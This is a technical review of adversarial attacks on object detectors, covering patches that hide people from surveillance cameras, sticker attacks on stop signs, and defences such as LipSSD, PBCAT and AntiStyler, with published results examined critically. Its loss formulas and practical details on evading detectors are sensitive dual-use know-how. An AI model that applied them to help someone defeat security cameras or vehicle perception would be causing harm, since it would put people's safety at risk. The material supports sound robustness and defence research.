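Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which Xie and colleagues published in 2017, is the oldest of the 23 attacks that Nguyen and colleagues list. It works on two-stage detectors. While computing the changes to the image, the attacker raises the overlap threshold for non-maximum suppression in the region proposal network to 0.9, so that the network discards a proposal only if it almost coincides with another. This leaves a dense set of proposals over each object. DAG assigns each proposal a random wrong label, then repeatedly changes the image to lower the score of the correct label and raise that of the wrong one. Attacking the whole set makes it less likely that a neighbouring proposal will still be labelled correctly.

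Chow and colleagues ran both attacks on Faster R-CNN, which had an mAP of 67.4 on clean images. DAG reduced it to 3.6 and TOG to 2.6. DAG took 8 seconds per image and TOG 1.7, but DAG's changes were much harder to see. DAG scored 0.999 and TOG 0.862 on structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look and is 1 for identical images. One reason is that DAG scales each pixel's change to the size of its gradient, so unimportant pixels hardly change. DAG also ran for more than 30 rounds, compared with ten for TOG.

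Daedalus targets one-stage detectors. To get more false boxes past NMS, its loss rewards high confidence in the detected boxes and low overlap between every pair of them. For example, two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels whose centres are 20 pixels apart horizontally have an IoU of 0.67, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 deletes one. If the attack shrinks both to 30 × 30 pixels around the same centres, the IoU falls to 0.2 and both survive. Doing this to thousands of candidates fills the output with small boxes. TOG's appearing attack also raises confidence, but its loss doesn't penalise overlap between boxes. Daedalus needs a lot of computation, however. Nguyen and colleagues cite an evaluation in which it needed more than 600 queries to the model per attack.

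### A comparison under equal limits

Nguyen and colleagues reran five open-source attacks under the same conditions. They used the 5,000 validation images of COCO 2017 and allowed ten queries per image, where a query is one round of feedback from the detector. They set an $L_\infty$ limit of 10 levels for the whole-image attacks, but DPatch and DPAttack, which are digital patch attacks, had no limit on the change to each pixel. CAT and EBAD build their patterns on one or more surrogates.

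| Attack | Faster R-CNN: mAP after attack (58.1 before) | YOLOv3: mAP after attack (52.8 before) |
|---|---|---|
| TOG, untargeted | 25.8 | 21.7 |
| TOG, hiding | 40.2 | 32.1 |
| TOG, appearing | 45.0 | 38.3 |
| EBAD, same model as surrogate | 45.1 | 41.2 |
| EBAD, both models as surrogates | 45.0 | 42.4 |
| CAT, both models as surrogates | 48.4 | 44.3 |
| DPAttack | 46.5 | 45.0 |
| DPatch | 54.4 | 50.7 |

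For three of these entries, the paper's percentage drop does not match the mAP. The two largest mismatches are for TOG's appearing attack on Faster R-CNN and DPAttack on YOLOv3. For TOG, an mAP of 45.0 would be a drop of 22.5%, but the paper gives 14.8%. For DPAttack, an mAP of 45.0 would be a drop of 14.8%, but the paper gives 22.7%. The ranking of the attacks in the middle of the table is therefore uncertain.

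TOG's untargeted version was clearly the strongest, but it did far less damage than in the original experiments. Chow and colleagues also attacked YOLOv3 on COCO images, with ten rounds and a slightly tighter limit, and reduced its mAP from 54.2 to 3.5. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote TOG for another software library and used different weights, and they warn that their results may differ from the original papers. A different step size or a coding difference could also explain the gap. DPatch was at a disadvantage because its designers intended it to run for thousands of rounds.

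### Transfer to other detectors

Attacks are much weaker when they have to transfer to another model. When Chow and colleagues computed TOG patterns on Faster R-CNN and applied them to SSD300, SSD300's mAP fell only from 76.1 to 75.8, although both models use the same backbone. Patterns from SSD512 worked better on Faster R-CNN, reducing its mAP from 67.4 to 36.0. UEA, an attack that trains a network to generate patterns, transferred more consistently than TOG from Faster R-CNN, but it changed some pixels by as much as 87 levels.

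Nguyen and colleagues tested transfer more widely by running EBAD on every pairing of seven detectors, using 500 images. A version of YOLOv3 with a small backbone lost 43% of its mAP when the attacker used the same model as the surrogate, the largest loss of the seven. It lost only 4% on average, the smallest loss, when the surrogate was a different model. A detector that is easy to attack with its weights can therefore still be hard to attack without them.

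DETR, the transformer detector without NMS, lost 8.0% when the attacker had its weights and 8.8% when the attacker used RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, as the surrogate. Nguyen and colleagues take the first figure as a sign that DETR is relatively robust. But a well-designed attack should do better with the target's own gradients than with another model's, so EBAD may have made poor use of DETR's gradients.

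They also tested GLIP and Grounding DINO, two vision-language detectors that were pretrained on images paired with text and can search for objects described in words. Patterns built on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 reduced the mAP of the GLIP models by 4% to 9% and that of the Grounding DINO models by 4% to 6%, compared with 17% for DETR. Random noise within the same limit lowered the largest Grounding DINO model's mAP by 2.5%, only slightly less than the attack's 4.1%.

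The attack was more effective when the attacker used four surrogates of different designs. The drop for GLIP then ranged from 6% to 14%, depending on the version. The largest Grounding DINO model dropped 14% on objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels, but only 3% on those larger than 96 × 96. The larger drop on small objects matters for a car that has to detect distant pedestrians, who appear small in the image.

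The newer detectors differ from the older ones in design, size and training data, so the experiments can't show which of these helped. The experiments also mostly measure resistance to patterns from older models. One GLIP model lost 15% in the smaller test when its own weights were used as the surrogate, and EBAD may not be the strongest attack against such a model.

Attacks designed for transformers support this caution. AFOG (Yahn et al., 2025) learns which regions of an image are vulnerable and concentrates on them, and it works on both transformer and convolutional detectors. It still optimises its pattern against the detector's final output. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) instead targets the encoder's attention, which determines how much each part of the image draws on every other part. It pushes the attention at object locations towards a corrupted pattern. In the paper's comparison,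 the strongest earlier attack left several objects detected, while the new one made the detections collapse under the same limit. Its patterns also transferred better than those of earlier attacks between DETR and DINO, a later detector of the same type.

### One pattern for a whole video

A universal pattern, which suits every frame, solves the timing problem in video but is harder to conceal. In *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025) designed one to hide objects from Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector that also outlines each object. They found that limiting the total change to the pixels, a common way to keep an attack sparse, produced flickering noise that trailed behind moving people and cars.

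The attack instead penalises the pattern's nuclear norm, which is calculated by treating each colour channel as a matrix and adding up its singular values. Each singular value measures the strength of one component of the matrix, formed by multiplying a column of values by a row. Penalising the sum therefore favours a few broad, regular structures, mostly in the background, over scattered noise. The optimisation averages the attack's loss over all the frames of a clip.

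On PETS 2009, a set of surveillance videos, the attack cut the number of boxes to 6% of the original, while the best earlier low-rank attack in the comparison left 63%. On footage of a road junction, the figures were 19% and 34%. Jacob and colleagues note that the method assumes a fixed camera, so it suits surveillance better than driving. Because the pattern is fitted to the frames of a given clip, the results don't show how well it would work on footage recorded later.

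### Predicting which images are easy to attack

Some images give way after one round and others resist for hundreds. In a study from September 2026, Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, tried to predict this from the clean image. They start with the gap between a detected person's confidence $s$ and the detection threshold $\tau$, written as $g = \log s - \log \tau$. They then estimate how far the image must move before the gap closes:

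$$d = \frac{2g}{b + \sqrt{b^2 - 2\kappa g}}$$

Here $b$ is the length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the gap shrinks, and $\kappa$ is the curvature in that direction. If the curvature is zero, the distance is $g/b$. If a detector finds two people with a confidence of 0.8 each and the threshold is 0.25, $g$ is 1.16 for both. With a gradient length of 2 for the first person and 0.5 for the second, the estimated distances are 0.58 and 2.3, so the second person should be harder to hide.

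The researchers compared the estimates with the number of rounds that white-box attacks on YOLOv8s needed. For PGD, the rank correlation was 0.98 on BDD100K, a driving dataset, and 0.92 on EventPed, a harder pedestrian dataset. For TOG, it was 0.61 and 0.70. The high correlations for PGD are not very surprising, because PGD follows much the same gradient that the estimate uses. TOG is a better test of whether difficulty depends on the image rather than the attack, and for it the estimates are useful but rough.

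Compared with an equal allocation, giving more rounds to the harder images raised PGD's success rate by 3.5 percentage points on BDD100K but lowered it by 0.4 points on EventPed. The definition of success is also lenient, since an image counts if even one person disappears.

### LipSSD as a defence

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. It often works best against the attacks used in training. Lébé and colleagues instead limit how strongly the network can react to any small change. A function $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz if

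$$\lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x) \rVert_2 \le L \,\lVert \delta \rVert_2$$

so with $L = 1$ the output can't change by more than the input does. If every layer satisfies this with $L = 1$, so does the whole chain. LipSSD applies such constraints to nearly all of SSD apart from the part that predicts box positions. That exception and the NMS step mean that the design offers no formal guarantee for the final detections.

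The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5. PASCAL VOC contains everyday objects, KITTI contains road scenes, and LARD contains simulated views of runways. The limits are $L_2$ distances.

| Dataset and limit | Model | Clean | PGD on class loss | TOG, hiding | TOG, appearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| PASCAL VOC, 3 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 37.4 | 41.4 |
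| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 32.7 | 21.1 |
| KITTI, 1 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 75.9 | 74.0 |
| LARD, 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 16.0 | 4.3 |
| LARD, 1 | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 47.7 | 45.8 |

The protection lowers clean mAP by 22 points on PASCAL VOC, a loss few operators would accept. The loss is small on KITTI and LARD, but the attacks there are also weaker than the limits suggest. An $L_2$ distance of 3, spread evenly over a 300 × 300 colour image, changes each value by about 1.5 brightness levels. A distance of 1, spread over the 1024 × 1024 images used for KITTI and LARD, changes each value by about 0.14 levels.

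The approach can also be combined with adversarial training. On PASCAL VOC, at a limit of 5, a less strictly constrained version trained this way kept 53.7 mAP under TOG's mislabelling attack, compared with 38.4 for an ordinary SSD with the same training. It did slightly worse than the ordinary SSD on the two attacks used in training. The constraints roughly double training time but don't slow detection.

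None of this shows that LipSSD would resist a printed patch. A patch that covers 1% of a 300 × 300 image and changes every value it covers by half the brightness range has an $L_2$ distance of 26, far beyond the limits tested. The constraint still holds at that distance, but it allows a large change in the output.

### Are digital attacks realistic?

An attacker who can rewrite frames on their way to a detector has simpler options that don't require gradients, such as replaying footage of an empty corridor, blacking out the feed or, with deeper access, deleting boxes from the output. Replay is also better against a guarded building, because a TOG pattern hides an intruder from the detector but not from a guard watching the same screen. This objection is convincing for cars and surveillance cameras.

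It is weaker when the attacker supplies the image. Someone who uploads a photograph to a website that screens for weapons can change every pixel but does not control the server, and wants other users to see the picture clearly, so a subtle change to the whole image suits them. However, such an attacker would rarely have the model's weights, so the modest transfer results indicate the danger better than TOG's near-zero scores.

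The other defence of these attacks is that they measure a model's worst case, whether or not anyone would carry them out. Lébé and colleagues describe them as a useful stress test. When TOG reduces a detector's mAP to almost nothing, it shows that harmful images exist within the limit. A high score after an attack is much weaker evidence that none exist, because a better attack might have found some. The mAP of 21.7 that Nguyen and colleagues measured for YOLOv3 under TOG would look like partial robustness if Chow and colleagues had not already reached 3.5.

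## A printed patch that hides a person

TOG needs access to every pixel after the camera has taken the picture. A patch attack changes a much smaller area, but the attacker can print the pattern and carry it in front of the camera. Thys and colleagues reported in 2019 that a printed board about 40 cm square, held in front of the body, made YOLOv2 miss the person holding it. Researchers still use their patch to test new attacks and defences.

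### From one label to many boxes

The idea comes from an attack on image classifiers. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a sticker that makes a classifier label a scene "toaster", whatever else is in it. In one demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, its label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence.

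The patch $p$ maximises the average log-probability of the target label $\hat{y}$:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

Here $A$ pastes the patch onto image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as a rotation. This is expectation over transformation, but it also averages over many images and locations so that the patch can work in scenes the attacker has never seen. An ordinary picture of a toaster was much less effective than the patch.

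Brown and colleagues think the attack works because the patch is more salient than any real object. In their account, a photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most salient one.

A detector can report both the banana and the sticker because they occupy different parts of the image. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label the patch "toaster" and leave the rest of the image unaffected. A person holding the sticker would then probably produce two boxes, one for the person and one for a toaster. To remove the person's box, the patch must lower the scores of candidate boxes that extend far beyond its own edges, and the classifier's objective does not reward that.

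A patch designed for a detector can affect objects it doesn't touch. The 2023 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that can make the detector miss every object from anywhere in the image. The patch reduced YOLO's mAP from 65.70 to 0.02. YOLO's large receptive field makes this possible.

### The loss, term by term

Thys and colleagues minimised a loss that combines the non-printability score, total variation (the smoothness term) and a term that lowers the detector's scores.

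Smoothness can affect how well a patch works even before it is printed. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used the same three kinds of term to hide cars seen from above. Their digital patch lowered the cars' objectness by 33% without the smoothness term and by 81% with a moderate weight on it. With a very large weight, the reduction was only 47%, because the patch became almost a single colour.

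Thys and colleagues tried three versions of the third term. One minimises the highest objectness score in the image, another the "person" class score, and the last the product of the two. The attacker's choice of score may matter, even though halving either one halves a candidate's confidence.

Lowering the "person" score usually raises the score of another class. If objectness stays high, the detector can keep the box and change its label, so the person is mislabelled rather than hidden. One patch optimised to minimise the product of objectness and the "person" score came to resemble a teddy bear, and the "teddy bear" class seemed to overpower "person". Such a patch also transfers less well to models trained without that class. Minimising objectness alone avoids both problems.

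Designing a patch for people is harder than designing one for stop signs, which all look much the same. Thys and colleagues therefore optimised their patch over many photographs from INRIA Person, a dataset of pedestrians. They used YOLOv2 to draw the "person" boxes, so the photographs needed no human labels. They then pasted the patch at a fixed position in each box, with random changes in size, angle, brightness and noise. An attacker could in principle use footage of the target site instead, which the researchers expected to work better but did not test.

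### How many people disappeared

Thys and colleagues measured the patch's effect by how many of a surveillance system's alarms it would prevent at a confidence threshold of 0.4.

| Patch on the person | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Minimises class score | 77.58% |
| Minimises objectness × class score | 39.31% |
| Minimises objectness | 26.46% |

The first row is 100% by definition, because the test treats YOLOv2's own detections on the clean images as the correct answers. It therefore leaves out anyone YOLOv2 missed in those images.

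A patch of random noise prevented 13% of the detections, and the objectness patch prevented 74%. The class-score patch was less than ten percentage points better than noise.

These are all digital results. Thys and colleagues pasted the patches into INRIA test images by the same process they had used in the optimisation, which favours the attack. For the physical test, they filmed people with a printed patch. They write that it "seems to work quite well", but they give no count of frames, people or distances, so the paper has no physical success rate. They found that the holder had to keep the board in the right position. In the digital test, too, the failures involved patches that were not centred on the person.

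Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, later measured how distance affects patch attacks. They printed 30 types of patch and photographed them from 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles of up to 90 degrees to either side. Across the 540 frames, average precision for people rose from 60 to 85 as the distance increased, so the patches hid people less well. The attacks also weakened in brighter light. Many surveillance cameras are more than 9 metres from the people they film, so the digital recall figures probably overstate the danger there.

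### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs access only to their own body or something they carry, not to the camera, the video stream or anyone else's property. They don't have to compute anything on site, because one patch works for many people and scenes. As Brown and colleagues pointed out for their sticker, one person can design a patch and share it online for others to print.

However, a guard watching the screen would see someone holding a brightly coloured board. The attack is therefore most useful where nobody watches the footage, or where software decides which clips a guard sees. The board also has to face the camera, so a second camera behind the person could defeat it.

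Designing the patch usually requires white-box access to the detector. Thys and colleagues needed YOLOv2's weights, which anyone can download. White-box access is a realistic assumption if the operator uses a public model unchanged, but less so if the operator has trained a private one.

### Transfer to other detectors

Thys and colleagues reported that their patches did not transfer well to very different detectors such as Faster R-CNN, and suggested optimising on several detectors at once. *T-SEA* (2022) achieves something similar with a single detector by varying the training images and randomly disturbing the network's internal computation at each step. The patch has to work on many slightly different versions of that detector, so it depends less on details that other detectors lack.

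The researchers designed a patch on each of eight detectors, called the surrogate, and tested it on the other seven. One patch reduced average precision to 1.73 on its surrogate and to an average of 9.16 on the other seven, 27.30 points lower than the Thys method achieved. Another reduced it to 5.76 on its surrogate but only to 40.28 on the others. A patch's effect on other detectors therefore depends heavily on the surrogate, and an attacker who can't query the target can't be sure which surrogate will work best.

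Newer detectors are vulnerable as well. In *AntiStyler* (CVPR 2026), Yankelev, Hofman and colleagues propose a defence against patches. For comparison, they also ran existing patches on seven undefended detectors, using INRIA images. None of the seven is YOLOv2, the detector on which Thys and colleagues based their attack.

| Detector | mAP without a patch | With the objectness patch by Thys and colleagues | With two patches from *T-SEA* |
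|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 94.9 | 45.6 | 17.6 and 17.3 |
| DETR | 91.8 | 47.1 | 23.3 and 30.6 |
| RT-DETR2 | 94.8 | 55.2 | 38.9 and 45.7 |
| SSD | 57.7 | 15.3 | 23.7 and 14.4 |
| YOLOv3 | 75.6 | 9.9 | 1.7 and 2.2 |
| YOLOv4 | 77.9 | 2.6 | 0.6 and 1.5 |
| YOLO11 | 85.4 | 44.2 | 54.0 and 57.8 |

The 2019 patch roughly halved the scores of Faster R-CNN, DETR and YOLO11, so it transferred better than its designers reported. Part of each drop comes from the patch covering the body, and the comparison didn't include a random-noise patch to measure that effect. Both newer patches did more damage than the 2019 patch on five of the seven detectors, but the 2019 patch did more on YOLO11.

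### Moving cloth and printed roofs

A patch on a held board stays flat, so most changes in its appearance come from rotation, scaling and brightness. On a T-shirt, folds hide some parts of the pattern and squeeze others together, and the folds change as the wearer moves. *DAP* (2023) adds simulated creases to the transformations used to optimise the patch. In its demonstration, a shirt with the resulting pattern still fooled a YOLO detector when creased, while a shirt with a natural-looking patch from a generative model did less well.

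The two shirts differ in how their patches are made as well as in the crease simulation. The generative model limits the attacker to pictures it can produce, whereas *DAP* changes the pixels directly and uses a similarity term to keep the patch looking natural. This greater freedom could explain part of *DAP*'s advantage. Clothing that covers the whole body has to work from every side as well as cope with folds.

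Woo and Lee examined most directly how much effectiveness a patch loses when it is printed, although they targeted cars and used a version of YOLOv3 trained on aerial images. They compared a patch on the car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. The table shows how far each lowered the detector's objectness score for the car. The printed results are for two stationary cars in sunlight.

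| Position | Digital patch | Digital random patch | Printed patch, first car | Printed patch, second car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 72.6% | 29.1% | 74.9% | 71.5% |
| Around the car | 85.5% | 20.7% | 57.1% | 25.2% |

The strips around the car were more effective than the roof patch on screen, but they lost much of their strength in print, while the roof patch kept nearly all of its. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips work by changing the car's surroundings, which depends on exact placement and viewing angle, while a roof patch always moves with the car.

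The comparison is less exact than it looks in the table, because the digital figures compare the same image with and without a patch, while the printed ones compare average scores from different frames. The printed tests also had no random patch as a control. Woo and Lee cite a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues for the table of printed results, so the printed patches may not be the ones Woo and Lee tested on screen. In a car park filmed from a drone, even the roof patch was unreliable, with reductions ranging from 25% to 79%.

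The choice of metric affects another of the study's conclusions. Woo and Lee concluded that simulating rain, fog and other weather during the optimisation did not help, because objectness fell less with the simulation than without it. But mAP was also lower with the simulation in all six of their comparisons. For the strips around the car, it was 4.93 with simulated weather and 7.46 without. The simulation therefore seems to have helped if the attacker's aim is to prevent detections.

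### Training the detector on patches

The obvious defence is adversarial training on images that contain patches. The attacker can then design a new patch against the retrained detector. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) repeated this exchange for several rounds with YOLOv10. A first-order patch targets the ordinary detector, a second-order patch targets the detector retrained on first-order patches, and so on.

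YOLOv10 has no objectness score, so the researchers lowered its confidence in "person" instead. The ordinary detector had an average precision of 0.59 for people on clean images, and 0.52 when plain grey squares partly covered some of them. In the simplest version of the experiment, the optimised patches lowered it by another 0.10 on average across all rounds. Each person had only a 50% chance of carrying a patch, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

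When the researchers retrained the detector only on the newest patches, it lost some of its resistance to older ones. Keeping the old patches in the training set prevented this, but retraining still restored only part of the lost precision.

Bayer and colleagues also tried the patches on 21 other YOLO models, none of them hardened. When each round used only the latest patches for training, second-order patches were more effective than first-order ones, but patches from later rounds were no better. When training kept all the old patches, later patches tended to be stronger, although the trend was uneven. An attacker might therefore harden a surrogate to get a better patch to use against other models. The experiments were entirely digital, and Bayer and colleagues caution that other settings could produce stronger patches.

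*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more effective form of adversarial training. It places a patch at a random position within an object's box, so that the detector can't learn to locate the object from the patch. It then divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes affect the detector most. Finally, it adds a faint perturbation to the whole image, limited to 4 brightness levels out of 255.

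The faint whole-image perturbation made the biggest difference. Against the Thys attack on Faster R-CNN, an undefended detector had an average precision of 37.3 at an IoU of 0.5. Training on patches alone did not help, giving 35.4. Adding the perturbation raised precision to 72.8, and choosing the squares by gradient raised it to 77.6. On clean images, the full method scored 95.4, compared with 96.2 for the undefended detector. The full method also defended against adversarial clothing, which was not part of its training.

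Li and colleagues tested the method against an attacker who knows the defence and has the retrained model's weights. Because the protection is in the weights, there is no separate filter to bypass. The gain depended heavily on the detector. For DN-DETR, a transformer, precision under the Thys attack rose from 2.4 to 56.3, but for the one-stage detector FCOS it rose only from 53.9 to 58.0. Li and colleagues did not test any YOLO models.

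The only physical evidence is four videos of people in adversarial clothing, and the trained detector found the wearers in most frames. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because attacks usually get weaker when printed. That is reasonable for any single pattern, but the aerial results suggest that the strongest attack in digital tests may not be the strongest once printed.

### Finding and masking the patch

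Other defences leave the detector unchanged and try to remove the patch from the image first. Zheng and colleagues compared eleven defences under the same conditions, with 13 attacks, 11 detectors and 94 types of patch on 94,000 images. The defences find patches in different ways:

- SAC and PAD use a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to a patch. NAPGuard and AD-YOLO instead detect a patch as if it were another object.
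- LGS smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Jedi looks for areas with unusually high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixels are, while Zmask looks for areas that activate the network too strongly.
- NutNet and DIFFender use generative models to find areas that don't look like ordinary image data.
- DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker are certified defences. They offer a mathematical guarantee, but only under strict assumptions, such as a limit on the size and number of patches.

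Under hiding attacks, average precision for people across all detectors was 30.74 without a defence. NutNet raised it to 76.53, PAD to 76.12 and NAPGuard to 75.94. NutNet also had the best worst-case result of the nine uncertified defences, at 55.79. PAD needed about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. It also did worse than many of the other defences in the physical test because it sometimes misidentified people as patches and masked them.

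Accuracy in locating the patch was a poor measure of how well a defense worked. NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet allowed fewer attacks to succeed. A mask doesn't have to match the patch exactly, as long as it disrupts the pattern and leaves enough of the person visible.

The certified defences were less accurate in practice. With one patch from *T-SEA* on YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker scored 69.16 and NutNet 87.42. ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers any patch within its assumptions, while NutNet's score applies only to the patches tested. ObjectSeeker also becomes much slower when it must allow for more patches.

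Unfamiliar patches can defeat a trained defence. Against an "invisibility cloak" pattern missing from its training data, SAC reached an average precision of only 4.17. After retraining on the benchmark's more varied patches, which still did not include the cloak, it reached 71.29. The same retraining raised AD-YOLO only from 18.29 to 22.36. Natural-looking patches from generative models were also harder for the defences to remove, although they did less damage to begin with.

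### Attackers who know the defence

All the benchmark scores above are for an attacker who ignores the defence. Li and colleagues tested several of the same defences on Faster R-CNN against an attacker who designs the patch to get past both the defence and the detector. The two studies used different images, attacks and trained models, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Defence on Faster R-CNN | Ordinary attacks, average (Zheng and colleagues) | Thys attack adapted to the defence (Li and colleagues) |
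|---|---|---|
| None | 46.37 | 37.3 |
| NAPGuard | 85.81 | 47.0 |
| LGS | 80.55 | 24.1 |
| AD-YOLO | 72.77 | 39.0 |
| Jedi | 68.08 | 64.4 |
| SAC | 65.78 | 57.1 |
| PBCAT | – | 77.6 |

NAPGuard was the strongest of these defences against ordinary patches but lost most of its advantage against an informed attacker. LGS did worse than no defence at all. It relies on sharp differences between pixels, so an attacker can evade it by making the patch smoother.

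Jedi lost very little. Li and colleagues call SAC the best of the defences that don't use adversarial training, but Jedi scores higher in their table. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Jedi is resistant because effective patches generally have high entropy, so an attacker who removes it to avoid detection also weakens the attack.

Zheng and colleagues ran their own adaptive attacks, which could bypass many of the defences. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD remained relatively robust. They attribute PAD's robustness to its large segmentation model, which makes it difficult to optimise a patch against the defence. This protection is weaker than Jedi's, since a better optimisation method might find a patch that works.

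*AntiStyler* tries to be fast enough for live use and to leave clean images almost unchanged. It relies on a way of measuring style from research on style transfer. A network processes the image and produces a set of feature maps, each showing where a certain visual feature occurs. The Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of features occurs together:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{k} F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at position $k$. Yankelev and colleagues found that areas containing patches have larger values in this matrix than ordinary areas do, and that images of random noise have similarly large values. Their defence therefore alters the image to move its style away from that of random noise. The pixels that change most are probably part of a patch, so the defence masks them, after a series of filters has removed stray pixels and filled gaps.

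On COCO images with patches made by projected gradient descent, the defence raised Faster R-CNN's mAP from 22.3 to 38.0 and left its clean score at 45.8. PAD reached 36.0 and NutNet 31.5 in the same test, so NutNet did not keep its lead from the earlier benchmark. The defence increased processing time from 43 to 93 milliseconds per image, while PAD took about 55 seconds.

Against the Thys objectness patch on INRIA images, the defence raised mAP from 45.6 to 82.0 on Faster R-CNN, but only from 44.2 to 52.0 on YOLO11. The researchers had tuned the defence on this patch, using other images. Faster R-CNN recovered even better against the *T-SEA* patches, which they had not used for tuning, with mAP rising from 17.6 to 94.9 in one case. The defence did worse against some natural-looking patches. With one of them, it lowered DETR's mAP from 46.5 to 41.6, presumably because the mask also covered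 useful parts of the image.

Yankelev and colleagues also designed attacks for three levels of knowledge about the defence. The black-box attacker only makes the patch smoother, the grey-box attacker can compute gradients through the style-removal model, and the white-box attacker can compute them through the whole defence, including the filters. The white-box case is the most demanding but also the hardest to test properly, because a step that either masks a pixel or leaves it alone gives the attacker almost no gradient to follow. An attack can therefore fail even when an effective patch exists.

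## Stickers on road signs, from classifiers to cars on sale

A road sign is in some ways easier to attack than a person. It is flat and stays in one place, so an attacker can design a pattern in advance and leave it there. But the camera moves. As a car approaches, a stop sign grows in the image from a few pixels to a large octagon within seconds, and the pattern has to work for most or all of that time. Researchers have used stop signs to attack classifiers that receive a cropped picture, detectors that have to find the sign in a scene, and cars that people can buy.

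### RP2 against cropped signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, introduced Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), an attack that makes a classifier give a road sign a chosen wrong label. It starts from photographs $x_i$ of a real sign at different distances, at different angles and in different light, and searches for one change $\delta$ that works in all of them:

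$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \; \lambda \lVert M\delta \rVert_p + L_{nps} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\big[J(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*)\big]$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the attacker may put a sticker and 0 elsewhere. The first term keeps the change small, and the second is a printability score like the one in patch attacks. $J$ measures how far the output of the classifier $f$ is from the target label $y^*$, and $T_i$ rotates and scales the change to fit the sign in each photograph. Unlike expectation over transformation, RP2 combines simulated transformations with real photographs, because Eykholt and colleagues thought simulation alone could miss physical effects. They also shaped the mask to look like graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing on signs.

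The researchers tested the attack on two classifiers of their own. LISA-CNN recognises 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN recognises German signs, with the stop signs replaced by American ones, with 95.7% accuracy. In the laboratory, they photographed a stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. With a few black and white stickers on the sign, LISA-CNN labelled it "speed limit 45" in all 15 photographs, and GTSRB-CNN labelled it "speed limit 80" in 12. They then filmed the sign from a car that approached at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The stickers produced the intended label in 84.8% of these frames on LISA-CNN and 87.5% on GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN classified an unaltered sign correctly in every frame.

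Some of the laboratory attacks succeeded only narrowly. At 5 feet and an angle of 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a score of 0.37 and "stop" a score of 0.31. Stickers that imitated graffiti lettering worked in only 10 of the 15 photographs, and all five failures were in photographs taken within 10 feet of the sign.

The researchers also cropped every image by hand, so the sign filled the picture much as it had during the optimisation. When they used partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the share of images given the target label fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases respectively, which is dangerous at a junction. But nobody crops images by hand in a moving car, and the attack was white-box. Eykholt and colleagues argued that an attacker could reconstruct a close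 copy of a car's model, but they did not try it.

RP2 needs a separate design for each type of sign. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) instead uses one or two plain black or white stickers meant to work on many signs.

### Does distance protect a moving car?

In July 2017, the same month the RP2 paper first appeared, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving car has a natural defence. A camera has a fixed resolution, so it can record a fine pattern only from nearby. In their view, any given pattern would fool a detector over a short range of distances and fail over the rest. The car could then take a majority vote over recent frames, and correct detections would outnumber the errors.

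To test this, they printed altered and unaltered stop signs on ordinary paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which made the signs look about as large as real ones a few metres away. An iterative attack similar to projected gradient descent reduced YOLO's detection rate from 65% on unaltered prints to 29% at 0.5 metres, but only from 28% to 27% at 1.5 metres.

This is weaker support for the argument than it first appears. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs, which left few detections for the attack to prevent. One attack, a pattern designed for a classifier, was also more effective from farther away. It reduced YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the pattern's coarser features, which a camera can still record from a distance.

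They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times. The detector rarely misclassified an altered sign. In the one case they describe, it reported a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in the rest. But none of their three methods averaged over distances and angles during optimisation. Their loss was also meant to suppress YOLO's entire output, including numbers unrelated to the sign, which they acknowledged might have weakened the attack. They left open whether any pattern could work under most viewing conditions.

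RP2's pattern was designed only for classifiers. In October 2017, Lu and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from the RP2 paper. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. This showed that patterns optimised for a small classifier do not carry over to a detector, but it did not test patterns designed for detectors.

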